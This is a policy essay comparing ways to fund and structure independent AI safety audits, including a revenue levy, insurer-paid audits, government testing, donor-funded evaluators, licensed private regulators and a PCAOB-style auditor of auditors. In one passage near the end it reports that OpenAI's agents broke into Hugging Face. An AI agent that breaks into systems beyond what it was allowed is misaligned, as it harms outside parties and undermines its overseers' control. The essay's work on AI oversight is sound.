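A compulsory levy would solve the problem of developers leaving. In September 2026 Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and in August Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. On those figures, a levy of 0.1% would raise:

0.001 × ($70 billion + $65 billion) = $135 million a year

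The levy might raise less at first, because annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is higher than its revenue over the past year. Adding Google and Meta would raise more, but the regulator would have to decide how much of their advertising revenue came from AI.

AVERI planned for a cost of $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, the $135 million levy would pay for about 290 person-years of work. The middle estimate of the supply of independent specialists was 48 person-years, which would cost $22 million, and the high estimate was 135 person-years, which would cost $62 million. Even at the high estimate, the regulator could hire every available specialist and have more than half of the levy left over.

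If the regulator tried to spend the whole sum on audits immediately, audit firms would bid against each other for the same people. Salaries would rise, but the number of experienced biosecurity testers would barely change for a year or two. It would be better to spend the surplus on training, secure computing and research into better tests. Paying for more of the same tests wouldn't ensure that the results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR is very difficult to do.

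The levy also wouldn't guarantee auditors access. An auditor with a $4 million public contract still can't examine an internal model if the developer refuses. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, warned in a call for research proposals that outside evaluators already face significant access constraints and that tighter security will make access harder. A law that creates a levy should therefore also require developers to give auditors access.

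The regulator could assign auditors at random from a qualified list, as the Gujarat experiment did. But if the regulator's income rose with developers' revenue, holding up a major release would reduce its budget. The legislature could avoid this by fixing the total budget in advance and dividing the cost among developers according to their revenue.

### When an insurer pays

Under an insurance model, a developer pays premiums and the insurer spends part of them on an audit. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, thinks insurers could demand independent evaluations before they cover AI developers or companies that rely heavily on AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. "Insurance moves fast," he said. AVERI's donors include AIUC, an AI insurance start-up that would benefit if his prediction came true.

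An insurer will pay for an audit when it saves more in claims than it costs. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $500 million policy, and an audit leads to repairs that cut the yearly chance of a full payout from 4% to 3.5%. The insurer saves an average of $2.5 million a year, so a $1 million audit is worth buying. If the policy covers only $100 million, the average saving is $500,000 a year and the insurer won't commission the audit.

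Insurers cap payouts to limit very large losses, but doing so here would remove much of their reason to pay for a deep audit of a frontier developer. Koivula and Tlaie say insurance will work only with strong liability laws, since AI risks can be global and systemic. The law would probably also have to require developers to hold a large policy. Otherwise a rich developer could drop an insurer with a strict auditor and bear the losses itself, or look for an insurer with a more lenient auditor.

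### When the government buys the audit or does the testing

A government can use public money to hire private auditors. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop tests of AI models: a government does it alone, works with a contractor, gives a grant to an outside organisation, or leaves it to the AI company. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop a test, and notes that the line between developing a test and running it can be blurred. A government that wanted stricter audits could separate the two by designing a test itself and paying a private firm to run it, which would leave the firm less room to go easy on an AI company.

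In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's main business was providing training data for AI, so it had strong commercial ties to the industry it would evaluate. The institute and Scale would develop the criteria together, but developers could decide whether to share their results with government institutes. If a government pays for an audit, it should own the report so that the developer can't withhold a bad result.

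Governments can also employ the testers, so that developers pay no fee. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government teams with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. But Anthropic also describes the work as voluntary, so the testers still need the developer's cooperation.

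Public testers and auditors on government contracts depend on politicians for their budgets. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will not interfere with their companies, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An agency under such a president may struggle to get money for a hostile audit. Multi-year budgets would help, as would having testers in more than one country. If the US cut its testing programme, Britain's institute could carry on, provided developers still gave it access.

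### What donations leave unchanged

Philanthropic funding lets an evaluator refuse a developer's fee, but it doesn't change who selects the evaluator. Reuters reported in October 2026 that experts were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers.

Donor funding can also make evaluators less independent of each other. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring across the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. Many of these organisations belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through donations and careers. One recurring name is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues also list him as working at AIUC, one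 of AVERI's donors.

Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people, and they don't show that anyone changed a finding. They matter most when evaluators check each other's work. If two organisations share advisers and donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between organisations with no such ties.

Donors' priorities can also affect which questions evaluators ask. Donors who worry mainly about human extinction may leave less money for problems such as fraud or discrimination. Donor funding can cause political problems too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. An official who distrusts the movement could use those ties to dismiss a sound report. A wider range of donors would help with both problems.

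### Private regulators with a government licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more radical arrangement, in which developers would pay private companies to regulate them:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. A private regulator shows that its methods achieve this outcome and receives a licence.
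3. Every company that the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, though it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government audits the private regulators, which have to keep achieving the outcome to keep their licences.

Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would write the detailed requirements itself, monitor the company and penalise violations. In Hadfield and Clark's banking example, it might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and require the bank to give that software access. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be closer to auditors, because they would report to the government, which would impose any penalties.

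Hadfield and Clark intend regulatory markets to solve two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough. Industry standards bodies have the expertise but end up making political choices, such as what counts as unfair discrimination, without answering to voters. In a regulatory market, the government would make these choices and private regulators would compete to find the best way of carrying them out.

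Under the first version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), private regulators would compete on price, convenience and better technology. They would not compete on how well they achieved public goals, because each would have to meet those goals to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark could accept much of Scholl's point about verifiers competing on speed and price, since their scheme is partly meant to find cheaper ways to reach the required outcome. The scheme fails if the government can't tell whether a regulator has reached that outcome.

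Measuring the outcome is fairly easy for bank fraud, because banks handle millions of transactions and a careless regulator's results will soon look worse than its competitors'. It is much harder for catastrophes. If ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster, there is a 60% chance that none will in five years, so a regulator that did nothing would probably have a perfect record. The government would have to judge regulators by something it could observe more often, such as how many attacks got past a developer's safeguards, and would need its own experts to check the results. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

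*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private standard-setting bodies, and developers could opt in to certification by one of them. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke the rules.

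This would give the private body power over developers. If the protection saved a developer $50 million a year in expected claims, the developer would accept strict supervision to keep it. But victims of misuse would bear part of the cost, because they could no longer sue the developer. The protection would also reduce developers' need for liability insurance, which makes this plan hard to combine with audits that insurers pay for.

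### An auditor for the auditors

A government could let developers keep paying auditors but have the auditors' work inspected. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit listed American companies. The AI version would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could revoke the accreditation of auditors that did poor work.

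Listed companies still pay their own auditors under the PCAOB. A similar oversight body for AI audits would leave that arrangement in place but make it riskier for an auditor to please a client, especially if the body repeated some of the tests. This would take few people, since ten AAL-2 audits take about 22 person-years and repeating a fifth of the work would take 4.4, at a cost of about $2 million. However, those people would come from the same small pool as the auditors and would take up about 9% of the supply, based on the middle estimate.

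Revoking accreditation is hard to use as a penalty when only two or three firms can do the work. The oversight body would need milder penalties it could use often, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients, or a requirement for another firm to review the next report. It could also publish its inspection results, which would give customers and investors some of the information about audit quality that they now lack.

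### The case for letting developers pay

Speed is the strongest argument for letting developers keep paying auditors. METR was working inside Anthropic within about a month of Dario Amodei's September 2026 pledge to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI had agreements with four evaluators by November. A levy would need a new law, a regulator to collect it and rules for spending it, and putting these in place could easily take two years.

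Developers can also spend heavily without a new tax. Anthropic's share of the commitment it made with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, more than a 0.1% levy would raise from Anthropic and OpenAI together. They also know when a model will be ready and can coordinate several specialists around that date. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas such as scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and gave testers early versions of the model.

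But developers moved this quickly under unusual pressure. ITPro reports that OpenAI announced its agreements after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the same week that California sued OpenAI. OpenAI also linked the assessments to its promises under the White House Accord. If public attention fades, a developer could let the contracts expire or offer worse terms.

Strict rules could reduce this risk and keep most of the speed. The law could require each developer to sign a multi-year contract with an accredited auditor and forbid it from dismissing the auditor without the regulator's consent. The regulator would receive the full report at the same time as the developer, and the oversight body would repeat some of the tests. The developer would still have influence, mainly through its initial choice of auditor, which would favor firms known for mild reports. To limit this, the regulator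 could draw three qualified firms at random and let the developer pick one. The developer could reject a firm with weak security or the wrong expertise, but it couldn't search the whole market for the most lenient auditor.
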